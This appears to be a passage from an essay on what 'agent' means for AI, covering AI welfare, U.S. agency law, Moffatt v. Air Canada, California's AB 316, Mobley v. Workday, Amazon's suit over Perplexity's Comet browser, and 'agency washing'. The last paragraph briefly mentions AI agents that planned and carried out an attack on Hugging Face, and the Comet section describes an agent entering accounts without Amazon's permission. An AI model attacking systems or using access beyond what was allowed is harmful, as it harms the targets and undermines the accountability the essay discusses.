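Veit replies in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* that a blank white field is the wrong kind of experience. Welfare depends on the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, and these should be connected to the being's desires. If an AI wanted to help people and felt satisfaction when it succeeded, we would readily say that success was good for it.

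Veit also points out that health is plausibly good for us and that a plant can be healthy, but we don't conclude that plants have wellbeing. This is a strong reply because Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede in a footnote that growing is good for a plant in a sense but doesn't give it wellbeing. They need to explain why satisfied desires are different, and a critic can say the only difference is that the desires we know best belong to beings who feel.

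In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) also require consciousness for moral patienthood. But they think a future machine might be a limited kind of moral agent without being conscious. We could then hold the machine responsible for its actions without owing it anything.

### Acting for a principal

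In law, "agent" has another meaning, which includes an estate agent selling a house for its owner. Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, compare this meaning with the engineering definitions and stress that a legal agent serves somebody else's purpose. This makes a legal agent almost the opposite of something that pursues its own goals. An estate agent who used the sale to advance their own aims would breach their duty to the owner.

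The standard summary of agency law in the United States is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the American Law Institute published in 2006. Courts often follow it, though it isn't a statute. Under its definition, agency arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another person, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents.

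The principal's agreement gives the agent authority. If an owner authorises an agent to accept any offer above $300,000 and the agent accepts $310,000, the owner has to sell. The owner may also be bound by a deal they never authorised if they led the buyer to believe the agent had authority to make it.

According to a comment in the *Restatement*, a computer program can't be a principal or an agent, because both must be persons, able to hold legal rights and owe legal duties. The comment describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions in a way nobody foresaw, its user is in the same legal position as the user of any other faulty tool.

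An LLM agent may seem to meet the other conditions because it works for a user, the user can stop it, and it may reply "Sure, I'll do that" to a request. Whether this reply is consent raises the same questions about mental states as before. But even a program that truly consented would not be a legal person. A company, on the other hand, can be a legal person even if it has no beliefs or desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini deny that Microsoft really has them, yet in law it is a person and can act as an agent.

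The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, adds to the confusion by using the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Its official comments describe such a program as a tool of the person who uses it, so two programs can make a contract that binds their users even though neither program is a legal agent.

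### The airline's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* shows that a court may have little need for the word "agent" when deciding who is responsible. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare afterwards, but linked to a page with the opposite instructions. The airline refused the refund, and Moffatt claimed $880, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*.

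The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. As the law firm Pinsent Masons explains, Moffatt had to show five things:

- Air Canada owed him a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It made the statement negligently.
- He reasonably relied on it.
- He lost money as a result.

None of these requires deciding what kind of thing a chatbot is. In February 2024 the tribunal found that Moffatt had shown all five. It held that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that customers don't have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, as Mondaq's *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me* reports.

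In the passage that McCarthy Tétrault's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* quotes, the airline argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". The tribunal said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and people often retell the case as if the airline had made that claim itself.

The argument fails on either reading. If the chatbot were the airline's agent in the legal sense, the airline would normally be responsible for what it told customers, as it would be for what a ticket clerk told them. If the chatbot were responsible for itself, it would have to be a legal person. The tribunal treated it as part of the website, and said it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or a static page.

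The ruling is a limited guide to LLM agents because the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts and this chatbot only gave information. If an agent buys the wrong ticket, there might be harder questions, such as whether the fault lies with the user's instructions, the scaffold or the model.

### Newer laws and rulings

California has since barred one version of the defence. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, people or companies that developed, modified or used an AI system can't claim in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that somebody else was partly at fault. The law doesn't define "AI agent" and doesn't need to, because it bars this defence for all AI systems, and its definition of artificial intelligence includes systems with varying levels of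 autonomy.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a dispute about software that screens job applicants, "agent" has its legal meaning and refers to the company that supplied the software, not the software itself. A federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that the claim could go ahead on the theory that Workday was an agent of the employers who had handed hiring tasks to it. The software's role in hiring decisions mattered to that theory. In May 2025, the judge allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40.

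In another California case, Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over its Comet browser, which can shop on Amazon from a customer's account. Perplexity argued publicly that an agent acting for a user should have the same permissions as the user. In March 2026 a federal judge sided with Amazon at a preliminary stage, finding strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Perplexity appealed. The customers' permission may show that Comet was working on their behalf, even if Amazon had not authorized its access.

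### Agency as something people grant

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), think the mistake begins earlier, when people treat agency as a property that a system has more or less of. They draw on anthropology and sociology to argue that agency depends on relationships, particularly on who has to answer to whom.

They compared six definitions of "agent" that AI researchers published in the mid-1990s, including those of Russell and Norvig and of Wooldridge and Jennings. For each, they asked whether it covered two things:

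- flexibility: controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react;
- accountability: being open to praise or blame, having a right to act, and having a duty to act.

All six definitions included some flexibility, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included any accountability. He wrote about agents that might be expected to return a favour. Timaite and Castelle suggest testing today's products in a similar way, by asking whether you would give one a gift and expect something in return.

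They warn that companies could shift blame onto their products by describing them as increasingly autonomous agents, a practice known as "agency washing" that Air Canada's argument comes close to. They would rather have regulators license particular uses and decide in advance who is responsible. California did this when it allowed driverless cars on its roads, and it later withdrew some permissions.

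This is good advice about responsibility, since people decide who is liable for a chatbot's mistake. It works less well as an account of agency in general. A wolf can hunt a deer although nobody holds it to account, which counts against Timaite and Castelle's claim that agency is meaningless without social accountability. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also planned and divided up their work before anyone had decided whom to blame. A regulator can make OpenAI answerable for such an attack, but the company's engineers can't learn from that decision whether the agents would try it again.
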